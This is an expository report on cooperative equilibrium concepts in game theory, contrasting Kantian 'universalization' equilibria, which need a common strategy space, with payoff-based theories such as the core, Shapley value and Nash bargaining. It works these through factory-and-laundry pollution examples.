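# Cooperative equilibrium concepts when agents have no common strategy space

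## What it means for players to share a strategy space

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on her own choices and those of others. Its standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, describes participants who each pursue their own interest and take everyone else's behaviour as given. They often reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several cooperative equilibrium concepts to describe the better outcome, and one family of these rests on the familiar moral advice to take the action you would want everyone to take.

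The advice is easy to apply among neighbours deciding whether to recycle, but hard to apply to a factory that dumps waste in a river and a laundry downstream that needs clean water, because the laundry has no waste to dump.

### The parts of a game

In a game with n players, each player i has a *strategy set* Sᵢ, the collection of actions open to her. A *strategy profile* s = (s₁, …, sₙ) lists one action for each player, with each sᵢ taken from Sᵢ. Player i's *payoff* at that profile, uᵢ(s), is a number that is larger the better she likes the result.

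Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, describe an experiment with about the smallest interesting game there is. Two strangers each choose circle or square. If both choose circle, each earns €10, and if both choose square, each earns €6. If they choose differently, the one with the square earns €15 and the one with the circle €1. (This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a conflict between private and joint interest.)

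Each player does better by choosing square, whatever the other does. She gets 15 rather than 10 if the other chooses circle, and 6 rather than 1 if the other chooses square. Both choosing square is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a profile from which no player gains by changing her own action alone. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would do better if both chose circle. Checking this takes no *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement about whether one player's gain is larger than another's, because it is enough that each player prefers 10 to 6.

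The trouble comes from an *externality*, an effect of one player's action on another's payoff that the first player has no private reason to consider. A player who switches from circle to square gains €5 for herself and costs the other player €9, whichever action the other has chosen.

### Changing one action and changing all of them

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, phrase the question behind Nash equilibrium as "What if I alone change my action?" Written out, a profile s* is a Nash equilibrium when, for every player i and every action x in her own set Sᵢ,

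uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(x, s*₋ᵢ),

where s*₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's actions, which stay as they are. Every comparison here is between two actions of the same player. Nobody ever has to say whether an action of hers resembles an action of someone else's, so the strategy sets can differ in size and in kind. One player may be setting a price while another picks a route home.

A Nash equilibrium does not depend on how a player describes her own actions, as long as each description picks out exactly one action. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, give an example with two countries that cut emissions. Country i cuts an amount qᵢ at a cost of kᵢ(exp(qᵢ) − 1), with k equal to 1/5 for the first country and 1/2 for the second, and its payoff is the total cut by both minus its own cost. Acting alone, each country cuts until its marginal cost reaches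 1, which gives q₁ = ln 5 ≈ 1.609 and q₂ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, at costs of 0.8 and 0.5. If the countries instead choose how much to spend, and the spending determines the cuts, they again spend 0.8 and 0.5. Sloev and Lianos show that under some Kantian concepts, these two descriptions can lead to different outcomes.

A player who reasons in the Nash way treats the other players much as she would treat the weather. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave twenty students the circle-and-square payoffs, with the temperature in Istanbul (below or above 16°C) in place of the other player's choice. All twenty chose square. When the other player was a person, 13 of 46 participants chose circle. The groups are small, but the stated payoffs were identical, so confusion about the numbers probably doesn't explain the difference. At least some people seem to reason differently when the other player is a person.

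Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked the cooperators in their treatments to pick a reason for their choice from a list. The most frequent pick was that joint earnings are higher this way, followed by the reason that circle, the cooperative action, is the choice one would like everybody to make. The two reasons sound alike and favour the same action in this game, but only the second requires an action that everybody could choose. Players can add up joint earnings in any game where payoffs are in money, whatever the actions are.

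A player acting on that second reason looks for the action s that maximizes uᵢ(s, s, …, s), her payoff when all players take s. This expression is defined only if s belongs to every player's strategy set. When all players have the same strategy set S, they have a *common strategy space*. The profiles in which all players take the same action form its *diagonal*, named for the cells that run from corner to corner in a two-player table with the actions in the same order along both sides. In the experiment, the diagonal has two cells, worth €10 and €6 to each player, so she chooses circle, which pays €10.

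The economist John Roemer built a theory on this comparison. Its basic concept, *simple Kantian equilibrium*, is an action that every player would most like all players to take. The theory assumes a common strategy space. Roemer's *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) begins with games in which every strategy is a "contribution", and his *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2019) has all players choose from one interval of real numbers. Others who took up the idea kept the restriction. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) defines Kantian equilibrium for a game with a common action set. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), which turns the concept into a learning algorithm, states that the Kantian question "presupposes a common action set".

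Having the same available actions is a weaker condition than being in the same position. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre alter their game so that when both players choose circle, one receives €1,000 and the other still receives €10. Despite this inequality, each player can still ask which action she would like both to choose, and each still answers circle. In other games with a common strategy space, the players' answers differ, so no simple Kantian equilibrium exists even though the question is meaningful to each of them. Without a common strategy space, the players cannot meaningfully ask that question.

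The diagonal may also contain no good outcomes. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that two people may eat best if one hunts and the other gathers, and badly if both do the same. Both people could do either task, so they have a common strategy space, but the efficient profiles lie off the diagonal.

### Shared lakes and polluted rivers

Kantian equilibrium can be defined for many externality problems because the players in them share a strategy space, although pollution, the most familiar example, may suggest otherwise.

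Dasgupta (1989), in *The Environment as a Commodity*, distinguishes reciprocal externalities from unidirectional ones. Herders on a common pasture impose reciprocal externalities, since each herder who adds a cow leaves less grass for everyone else's cattle. The externality is unidirectional when a timber merchant clears upland forest and causes floods for lowland farmers, who do nothing comparable to the merchant.

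Roemer's two standard cases are both of the pasture type. One is a public good, where each person's payoff rises with what the others contribute. The other is a lake, where each person's catch takes more effort the more the others fish. People acting alone contribute too little and fish too much. Roughly, this is because at a Nash equilibrium each fisher has expanded her catch to the point where catching slightly less would barely lower her own payoff but would benefit each of the others. They would therefore all gain if they all cut back a little.

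When players share a strategy space, each can ask, "What if everyone did this?" In the simulated fishery that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, every agent picks its monthly catch from the same eight sizes, from 0 to 50 tons. A full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever remains after the harvest doubles, up to that capacity. If everyone takes 10 tons, the remaining 10 per agent grow back to 20, so each agent catches 120 tons over twelve months. Five agents that had learned only from their own rewards asked for about 48 tons each on average. They got 20 each, which emptied the lake in the first month and left nothing to catch in the second. An agent can compare "everyone asks for 10" with "everyone asks for 50" because every agent can ask for either amount.

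The timber merchant cannot usefully ask the same question, because if he imagines everyone clearing another hectare, the lowland farmers have no forest to clear. A farmer who would gladly see everyone log less is already logging nothing. Dasgupta's remedies fit this difference. For the commons, he recommends that the users jointly restrict their use, so that everybody does the same thing. Where one party harms another but not the reverse, he looks to compensation. Under the usual rights of polluters, the farmers would have to pay the merchant to slow down, which Dasgupta calls "morally bizarre" before saying that it is how things are. Cooperation of that sort consists of two different acts, restraint by one party and payment by the other.

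So the claim that Kantian equilibrium is undefined for externality problems is right about a polluter facing a victim but wrong about fisheries and public goods. Dasgupta sorts externalities by the direction of the damage, whereas the Kantian question makes sense only if the players have an action in common. The two distinctions usually coincide, but they need not. Suppose two firms on one river each choose how much waste to discharge, and only the downstream firm is harmed by the other's waste. Both firms can still ask "what if both of us discharged half as much?", though they will probably answer differently. If instead one firm harms the other with smoke and is harmed by the other's noise, the damage runs both ways, but they have no common action to ask about.

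The word "reciprocal" also has an older use that can cause confusion. Pitchford and Snyder (2007), in *The identity of the generator in the problem of social cost*, recall that the economist Ronald Coase regarded all externality problems as reciprocal and saw little value in distinguishing the generator of an externality from its recipient. For example, a polluter dirties a laundry's washing only if the two are near each other, and either could move. Coase may well be right that either party could prevent the harm, but only the polluter has waste to cut.

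### A factory and a laundry

This report compares the theories using two invented games. In both, an upstream factory and a downstream laundry choose at the same time, without a contract.

In the *discrete game*, the factory either dumps its waste or filters it at a cost of 2. The laundry can stay and pay nothing, stay and pay the factory 3, or move upstream of the factory. Clean water is worth 5 to the laundry if it stays. Moving is worth 1 after expenses, whatever the factory does. The factory receives the payment whether or not it filters. The table gives the factory's payoff first and the laundry's second.

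| | Laundry pays nothing | Laundry pays | Laundry moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory dumps** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 1 |
| **Factory filters** | −2, 5 | 1, 2 | −2, 1 |

The factory gets 2 more by dumping than by filtering in every column, so it dumps if it considers only its own payoff. If the factory dumps, the laundry gets 0 by paying nothing, −3 by paying and 1 by moving, so it moves. Dump and move is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, with payoffs (0, 1). Letting the players randomise adds no other equilibrium, because dumping is strictly better for the factory whatever the laundry does.

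Filter and pay gives (1, 2) and is the only cell that is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium. It is also Pareto-efficient, since no other cell gives the factory at least 1 and the laundry at least 2. Two other cells are efficient: dump and pay, the best cell for the factory, and filter and pay nothing, the best for the laundry. However, each of these leaves one player worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. A theory of cooperation should therefore have some way of reaching filter and pay.

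The rule "do what you would want everyone to do" does not apply to the factory and the laundry because their payoff table has no diagonal, where both would take the same action. The factory has two actions and the laundry three, so the actions cannot be matched one to one. Pooling the five actions into one set does not help. The resulting table would have 25 cells, but the situation defines payoffs for only six, none of them on the diagonal. A diagonal cell would be an outcome such as "both filter", and the laundry has no option to filter factory waste.

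Giving both players the same number of actions would not determine which actions correspond. Suppose the laundry cannot move, so that each side has two actions. Pairing filtering with paying and dumping with paying nothing gives matched profiles worth (1, 2) and (0, 0), and both players prefer the first. Pairing filtering with paying nothing and dumping with paying gives matched profiles worth (−2, 5) and (3, −3), and the players prefer different ones. The first pairing looks more natural because filtering and paying are both costly favours to the other side, but that is a judgement about what the actions do, which the lists of actions alone do not contain. A rule stating which actions of different players count as alike is a *likeness relation*, and anyone who applies the Kantian question to this game has to supply one.

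In the *continuous game* the factory chooses how many tonnes of waste to abate, a number a from 0 to 3, and the laundry chooses a payment t of at least 0, say in thousands of euros. The payoffs, also in thousands of euros, are

- factory: t − a²/2
- laundry: 6a − a² − t

Each additional tonne of abatement costs the factory more (0.5, then 1.5, then 2.5) and helps the laundry less (5, then 3, then 1). If the two act independently, the payment t does not depend on the abatement a, so any abatement lowers the factory's payoff and it sets a = 0. Likewise, a does not depend on t, so any payment lowers the laundry's payoff and it sets t = 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and both payoffs are 0.

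We can find the efficient outcomes by adding the two payoffs, since each euro paid leaves one player's payoff and enters the other's undiminished. The payment cancels, leaving 6a − (3/2)a². The slope of this sum is 6 − 3a, so it is largest at a = 2, where it equals 6. If the factory abates less than 2 tonnes, a little more abatement with a suitable payment makes both players better off. If it abates more than 2 tonnes and receives a payment, a little less abatement with a suitably smaller payment makes both better off. The only other efficient outcomes have the factory abating more than 2 tonnes for no payment. There, any change that helps the factory hurts the laundry, which cannot receive money from the factory in return. But the factory loses more than 2 in these outcomes, which leaves it worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. Among the profiles that leave both players at least as well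 off as at that equilibrium, efficiency therefore requires a = 2.

It does not fix the payment, t. At a = 2 the factory gets t − 2 and the laundry gets 8 − t, so both gain from any payment between 2 and 8, and t determines how they divide the total of 6. At t = 5 each gets 3.

The players do not share a strategy space just because both choose numbers, since which choices count as the same depends on the unit of payment. If the payment is counted in thousands of euros, "both choose 2" means that the factory abates 2 tonnes and the laundry pays €2,000, with payoffs of (0, 6). If it is counted in units of €500, the laundry pays only €1,000 and the payoffs are (−1, 7). The Nash equilibrium and the efficient level of abatement are the same in either unit.

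## Cooperation defined by payoffs alone, 1944 to 1969

The oldest theory of cooperation in games needs no likeness relation. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern described cooperation by the payoffs each group of players can obtain together. Others built *cooperative game theory* on this description, and none of its main concepts requires a common strategy space. An action matters only through its payoffs, so nobody has to decide whether filtering waste resembles paying for clean water. But the theory assumes that players can make agreements and that somebody enforces them.

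### What a group can secure

A *coalition* is any group of players, from a single player up to everybody. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each coalition S a number v(S), its *worth*. The rule that assigns these numbers is the game's *characteristic function*. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, write the formula as

v(S) = max min Σ uᵢ(σ_S, σ₋S).

The sum runs over the members of S. The maximum is over σ_S, the joint plans open to the coalition, and the minimum is over σ₋S, the joint plans open to everyone else. A joint plan is either a list of one action for each member, taken from that member's own strategy set, or a lottery over such lists. So v(S) is the largest total that the coalition can guarantee, even if everyone outside it does whatever hurts it most.

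In the discrete game, the factory can secure at least 0 by dumping, and the laundry can secure 1 by moving. Neither can secure more, even by randomising, so their worths are 0 and 1. Together they can choose any of the six cells. The largest total is 3, which they reach when the factory filters and the laundry stays, whether or not the laundry pays. In the continuous game, each can secure 0 alone, and together they can reach 6.

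Adding up payoffs in this way requires two assumptions, which Kaneko and Wooders distinguish. *Side payments* means the rules let players give each other money. *Transferable utility* means each player's payoff is the value she puts on the outcome plus the money she receives, so a euro raises the recipient's payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the payer's. This holds if the amount she would pay for a change doesn't depend on how much money she has, which is plausible when the sums are small compared with her income, but not for a laundry that the payment would bankrupt.

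When money moves freely, the total of 3 is a short way of describing all the efficient pairs of payoffs that the two players can reach, such as (0, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Kaneko and Wooders reject reading it as an interpersonal comparison, in which a gain to the laundry counts for as much as a gain to the factory. The description works only if the payoffs are amounts of money. If we double all the laundry's payoffs, its preferences stay the same, but the largest total becomes 8, which the players have no means of dividing as they like.

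### Dividing the total

The *core* contains every division of the total that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and its game-theoretic form to Donald Gillies in 1959. In the discrete game, the core consists of the divisions of 3 that give the factory at least 0 and the laundry at least 1, from (0, 3) to (2, 1). With two players, the core excludes only divisions that are wasteful or that one player would refuse, so it does not determine how they split the extra 2 that cooperation creates.

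With more players, the core can be empty. Serrano gives the example of a parliament in which one party has 35 seats, five others have 13 each, and any majority wins a prize of 1. If the large party takes everything, the five small ones can form a majority and take 0.2 each. The large party can then win over two of them by offering each a third of the prize. However the prize is divided, some majority can overturn the division.

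Lloyd Shapley wanted a single fair division for every game, and in 1953 he found one. Imagine the players joining the coalition one at a time, in random order. Each receives what she adds to the worth of those already there, and the *Shapley value* is her average over all the orders. For player i in a game with n players, it is

Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

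- The payoffs add up to the worth of the full group.
- Players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same.
- A player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If we add two games together, each player gets the sum of what she would get in each.

In the parliament, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth out of six, so its value is 1/3. Each small party gets 2/15.

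In the discrete game, the factory adds 0 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives after the laundry, an average of 1. The laundry adds 1 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives after the factory, an average of 2. The Shapley value is (1, 2), the same payoffs that filter and pay gives. In the continuous game, the Shapley value is (3, 3).

### Nash's bargain

John Nash reached the same divisions by a different method, which doesn't require money. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain from an agreement. He described their situation by the pairs of payoffs they could agree on, including those from lotteries, and by the *disagreement point*, the pair they get if they fail to agree.

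Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no actions in common, since Bill can't hand over a pen and Jack can't hand over a whip. Nash needed only the value each places on each object.

He required that no available agreement be better for both people than the solution, and that the two gain equally whenever the set of possible payoffs is symmetric between them. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the solution. The solution also should not depend on the choice of zero and unit for each person's utility, because a person's preferences, even over lotteries, determine her utility numbers only up to that choice.

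These conditions leave one solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. The units can be chosen so that this agreement gives each person a gain of 1, which makes the maximum product 1. Then no available agreement has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of the original would have a product above 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. In that larger set, efficiency and equal treatment leave only (1, 1). Removing the unavailable options doesn't change the solution.

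In the solution for Bill and Jack, Bill gives up everything but the box, and Jack gives up everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball as well, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 rather than 17) but a smaller product (56). If we triple all of Jack's numbers, the solution has the larger sum (27 rather than 26) and still has the larger product. This is why economists usually hold, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* notes, that Nash's solution involves no interpersonal comparison.

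The disagreement point of the discrete game is (0, 1), the payoffs of dump and move. If the players can transfer payoffs, their gains add up to 2, and the product of the gains is largest when each gains 1, which gives (1, 2) again. The solution in this game is the same without transfers, because filter and pay has the largest product even if the players can agree only on one of the six cells or a lottery over them. In the continuous game, with disagreement point (0, 0), 2 tonnes abated and a payment of t, the product of the gains is (t − 2)(8 − t). This is largest at t = 5, so the solution is (3, 3).

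### Agreements that someone has to enforce

These solutions assume a contract, but the factory and the laundry have none, so either would gain by breaking its side of an agreement to filter and pay. Serrano notes that cooperative theory mostly assumes that a coalition has formed and can achieve certain payoffs, without explaining which choices produce them.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived the same solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player acts for herself. Economists call the search for such models the Nash program. Serrano describes one, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that leads to the Shapley value. In it, a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If anyone rejects it, the players may start again, or the proposer may have to leave with only what she can secure alone. In the discrete game, suppose a rejection always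 ends the talks. The proposer then offers the other player only what that player could secure alone and keeps the whole surplus of 2. Since each player is equally likely to propose, they get (1, 2) on average. As a fresh start becomes more likely, both players' proposals move closer to (1, 2).

This shows how self-interested players might negotiate a contract that gives (1, 2). But somebody must still enforce the contract, and it doesn't help a factory and a laundry that must each decide alone what to do. The advice to do what you would want everyone to do was meant for people who must decide alone.

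### When a coalition's worth depends on outsiders

Externalities are also a problem for the payoff-based theory. *The Bargaining Problem* covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, which excludes a factory that dumps waste on a laundry. The problem does not arise in the two running games, because the worst that each player can do to the other is also what it would do out of self-interest. The worths therefore equal the Nash equilibrium payoffs.

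Von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula can give a player a worth below its equilibrium payoff. In the emissions example of Sloev and Lianos, each of two countries benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own. When each acts alone, their equilibrium payoffs are about 1.50 and 1.80. The formula gives them worths of only 0.81 and 0.19, because it assumes that the other country cuts nothing. Together the countries can reach 4.08. If they can transfer payoffs, the Shapley value calculated from these worths gives the second country 1.73, less than it would get with no agreement. The formula in effect treats the first country's threat to stop cutting as credible, although the country would have no reason to carry it out. If the equilibrium payoffs are used as the worths instead, the countries get 1.89 and 2.19.

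Economists label the rival definitions of worth with Greek letters:

- The α version is von Neumann and Morgenstern's: the coalition commits itself to a plan and the outsiders then do their worst.
- In the β version, the outsiders commit themselves first and the coalition replies. With transferable payoffs and joint lotteries, this gives the same number as α.
- In the γ version, the outsiders split up and each pursues her own interest, while the coalition acts as one player.

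With three or more players, what a coalition can get may also depend on whether the outsiders cooperate among themselves. Suppose three towns share a lake. Each can clean its sewage at a cost of 3, and each town that cleans produces a benefit of 2 for every town, itself included. A town acting alone does not clean. Two towns that cooperate both clean and get 1 each, and if all three clean, each gets 3. If one town leaves an agreement among all three and the other two stay together, they go on cleaning and the town that left gets 4 without cleaning. If the other two split up, nobody cleans and it gets 0.

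The core depends on which of these the towns expect. If a departure breaks up the group, as under γ, the division (3, 3, 3) is in the core. If the other two stay together, each town can demand 4, but the total is only 9, so the core is empty.

The core can be empty even when nobody disputes what outsiders would do. Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, studied a game in which each player has a bag of garbage and must leave it in somebody's yard. If there are three players and each bag lowers the yard owner's payoff by 1, any pair can leave both its bags with the third player and receive only his, so a pair's worth is −1. All three together must keep all three bags, so their worth is −3. In the core, each pair would have to get at least −1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the three players would need a total of at least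 −1.5, but they have only −3. Whatever they agree on, some pair can do better by leaving both its bags with the third player.

Chander concludes that a characteristic function cannot describe situations in which a coalition's payoff depends on which other coalitions form. The usual replacement is a *partition function*, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in the 1960s. It assigns a coalition a separate worth for each way the other players can group. In the lake example, a single town has a worth of 4 when the other towns are together and 0 when they are apart.

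The partition function represents the problem accurately but doesn't determine what a departing coalition should expect. Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, assumes that the players left behind face a smaller game of the same kind and settle on an outcome in its core whenever they can. In the lake example, the two remaining towns therefore keep cleaning, since a total of 2 is better than nothing, and the town that left can count on its 4. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, use axioms close to the usual ones for the Shapley value and derive upper and lower bounds on each player's payoff, where the original axioms gave a single number.

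None of these difficulties comes from differences between the players' actions. The three towns have the same two actions, and the countries all make the same kind of choice, which is how much to cut.

### Bargaining when players can only rank outcomes

Nash's solution uses both each player's ranking of the outcomes and her attitude to lotteries, which measures how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, a conference paper published in 1969, Shapley (1967) showed that some information of this kind is indispensable for two players.

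Safra and Samet, in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, define a solution as a rule that assigns each player a payoff in every bargaining problem, using only the disagreement point and the frontier of efficient payoffs. A solution is *ordinal* if transforming the players' payoffs transforms the solution in the same way, for any continuous transformations that preserve each player's ranking. The transformations may differ between players. A solution is efficient if it always lies on the frontier, and symmetric if exchanging the players' positions exchanges their payoffs. For two players, no solution is ordinal, efficient and symmetric.

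The continuous game shows why. Its efficient agreements that leave neither player worse off than the disagreement point, (0, 0), are the pairs of payoffs that add up to 6. Relabel each factory payoff x as x²/6, and each laundry payoff y as 6 − (6 − y)²/6. Each relabelling preserves the order of payoffs from 0 to 6. Together they turn every pair that adds up to 6 into another such pair, and leave (0, 0) unchanged. The relabelled problem is therefore identical to the old one and must have the same solution. But if the solution was (3, 3), ordinality requires it to become (1.5, 4.5), a contradiction.

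The same happens to every efficient agreement except (6, 0) and (0, 6), where one player takes everything. The only other points the relabelling leaves in place are the disagreement point and (6, 6), which is unattainable. So an ordinal solution cannot give both players a gain from a feasible agreement, even if we don't require symmetry.

The proof assumes that two problems with the same payoffs must have the same solution, whatever the players are actually doing. This assumption is also what made a common strategy space unnecessary. A rule that could refer to tonnes and euros might pick "abate 2 tonnes and pay 5" under every relabelling, though it would need some reason for choosing 5.

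The proof also needs a continuous range of agreements. If the players of the discrete game can agree only on one of the six cells, no order-preserving relabelling can move one cell onto another and leave the problem unchanged. The cell (filter, pay) is the only one that both players prefer to (dump, move), and each can see this from the rankings alone. If they can agree on lotteries or on payments of any size, the impossibility result holds again.

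With three players, an ordinal, efficient and symmetric solution does exist. For example, three people can share 6 if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. We first find three numbers such that replacing any one of them with that person's disagreement payoff, 0, gives an efficient division. Each pair must then add up to 6, so all three numbers are 3. The payoffs (3, 3, 3) add up to more than 6, so they aren't feasible, but we can use them as the new disagreement point and repeat the step. This gives 1.5 each, then 2.25, then 1.875, and the sequence converges to (2, 2, 2). The solution is ordinal because each step depends only on whether a list of payoffs lies on the frontier and whether two payoffs of the same person are equal, and order-preserving relabelling changes neither.

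With two people, the same construction leads from (0, 0) to (6, 6) and then back to (0, 0), so the sequence never settles. Safra and Samet prove that with three people each step has exactly one answer. With four or more, a step can have several answers, so they extend the construction by taking each player's smallest value among the answers when the starting point is below the frontier, and her largest when it is above. Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, also gives a three-person bargaining game based on offers between two players at a time. Its equilibrium approaches an ordinal solution as the players have more time to agree.

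For a pair such as the factory and the laundry, though, a bargaining theory must measure how much each side cares. Shapley thought this realistic, since people who bargain must decide how badly they want something as well as what they want. He also proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if we can rescale the players' utilities so that the outcome gives them equal gains and the largest total. Bill and Jack's trade passes this test. If we multiply Jack's numbers by 2.4, each gains 12, and no other trade has a larger sum. Nash's solution therefore includes an interpersonal comparison of utility, but the bargain itself determines that comparison.

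Other solutions compare players' gains. The *egalitarian solution* gives all players equal gains. Ehud Kalai studied it in 1977, and recent work also derives it from a form of universalisation. It is unchanged by relabelling payoffs only if every player's payoffs are relabelled in the same way. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, Myerson (1977) showed that any two-person solution satisfying four conditions must equalise gains on some pair of utility scales. One of these conditions concerns how solutions to successive bargaining problems fit together.

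## Cooperation as everyone doing the same thing, 1975 to 2004

The bargaining theories of the 1950s and 1960s assume that somebody will enforce the bargain. Work that began in the 1970s drops that assumption. Each person decides alone, but first asks what would happen if everybody did the same. When people are in identical positions, this leads them to an efficient outcome. When their positions differ, somebody first has to define "doing the same".

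### Identical people and a public good

In *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics*, Laffont (1975) applied the idea to identical people who can contribute to a *public good*, something that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. Each person assumes that everyone else will contribute the same amount as she does. They then provide the efficient amount without a tax.

For example, take two people with an income of 2 each. Each contributes z and keeps the rest, x = 2 − z. Her payoff is Z·x, where Z is the sum of the two contributions. If she takes the other's contribution z₂ as given, her best choice is (2 − z₂)/2. At the Nash equilibrium both therefore contribute 2/3, and each gets 16/9, or about 1.78. If each instead assumes that the other will match her contribution, her payoff is 2z(2 − z), which is largest at z = 1. Both then contribute 1, and each gets 2.

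The reasoning works for any number of identical people. The supply of a public good is efficient when the amounts its beneficiaries would each pay for one more unit add up to the cost of that unit. Someone acting alone stops contributing once another unit is worth no more to her than it costs, even though everyone else would still benefit from it. In Laffont's economy, each of n people expects every euro she gives to bring in n euros in total, so she continues until another unit is worth only 1/n of its cost to her. Since everyone values that unit equally, the n values add up to its full cost.

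Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, observes that symmetry has two effects here. People with the same income and tastes want the same common contribution, so they all make the same choice and what each of them imagined comes true. They also gain equally (by about 0.22 in the example), so nobody can complain that the others gained more from cooperating.

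### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, makes the same calculation from logic, without appealing to morality. A 1983 column describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each had to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and he used the reply in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two Cs earned $3 each and two Ds earned $1 each. A D against a C earned $5 and left the C with nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. But each would earn more by sending D than C, whatever the others sent.

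Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the matter, there is one correct answer and every perfect reasoner will find it. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without any contact. All twenty replies should likewise be the same, so everyone will get either $57 or $19, and choosing C gets them the $57. Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

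This can sound like a belief that one person's choice causes another's. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who calls Kantian reasoning magical thinking for this reason. Hofstadter denied any such influence. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her belief about what the other child has written without changing the other child's answer. For the same reason, he thought you should cooperate even if the other players' replies were already in sealed envelopes on your desk. His argument works only if your choice is good evidence about theirs, which depends on how similarly you all reason.

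His friends did not reason similarly enough. Fourteen sent D and six sent C, so the defectors got $43 each. The cooperators got $15 each, less than they would have got if everyone had defected. Some of the C choices had nothing to do with the argument. One friend flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector.

Similarity can also work against cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Suppose refraining looks like the obvious choice to you, but you have a slight doubt. If the others are like you, all nineteen have the same doubt, so somebody is quite likely to press. That gives you a much better reason to press than the doubt alone did.

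Hofstadter's argument uses symmetry in both of the ways Grillo describes. The players face the same problem, so they should reach the same answer, and their payoffs are the same, so that answer is worth $57 to each of them. The factory and the laundry would be solving different problems, so even if both reasoned perfectly, neither would have grounds to expect the other to reach "the same" answer.

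Doing the same thing can include randomizing with the same probability. In what Hofstadter called the Platonia dilemma, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one person claims. They all get nothing if everyone claims or nobody does. If each claims with probability p, the chance that a given person wins is p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is largest at p = 1/20. Exactly one person then claims about 38% of the time. Someone whose random draw is not to claim will be tempted to claim anyway, since she has nothing to lose, but if everyone in her position did so, all twenty would claim and nobody would win.

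### Roemer's definition and when it works

Roemer later gave the idea a general form. In a game where all players choose from the same set, an action E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i and every action E in the set,

Vᵢ(E*, E*, …, E*) ≥ Vᵢ(E, E, …, E),

where Vᵢ is player i's payoff. Unlike Hofstadter, Roemer doesn't claim that it is rational to reason this way with strangers in a game that really happens only once. He thinks people do it when experience or custom gives them grounds to trust each other.

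A simple Kantian equilibrium exists if one of the profiles on the diagonal is the best of them for every player, even if the players rank the rest differently. Symmetric games meet this condition because everyone gets the same payoff at each point on the diagonal. Two actions can still tie for best. *Game-Theoretic Models* gives a game with three actions in which two are equally good if both players choose the same one, but the players get the worst outcome in the table if each chooses a different one of the two.

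A game is *strictly monotone* if every player's payoff always rises when others increase their actions, as with contributions to a public good, or always falls, as with fishing on a shared lake. Roemer proved that a simple Kantian equilibrium of such a game is efficient, whether or not the payoffs are symmetric.

Suppose that E* is the equilibrium level of fishing, and that some other profile would leave nobody worse off and somebody better off than if everyone fished at E*. If people fish different amounts in that profile, take the person who fishes least. She would do better still if everyone else cut back to her level, so she would prefer everyone fishing at her level to everyone fishing at E*. This contradicts the definition of E* as the level she most wants everyone to choose. If everybody fishes equally in the other profile, whoever gains from it prefers that common level to E*, which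 also contradicts the definition. For a public good, the same argument works with the person who contributes most. The proof relies on the common strategy space, as the definition does, because it compares players' actions to find the smallest or the largest.

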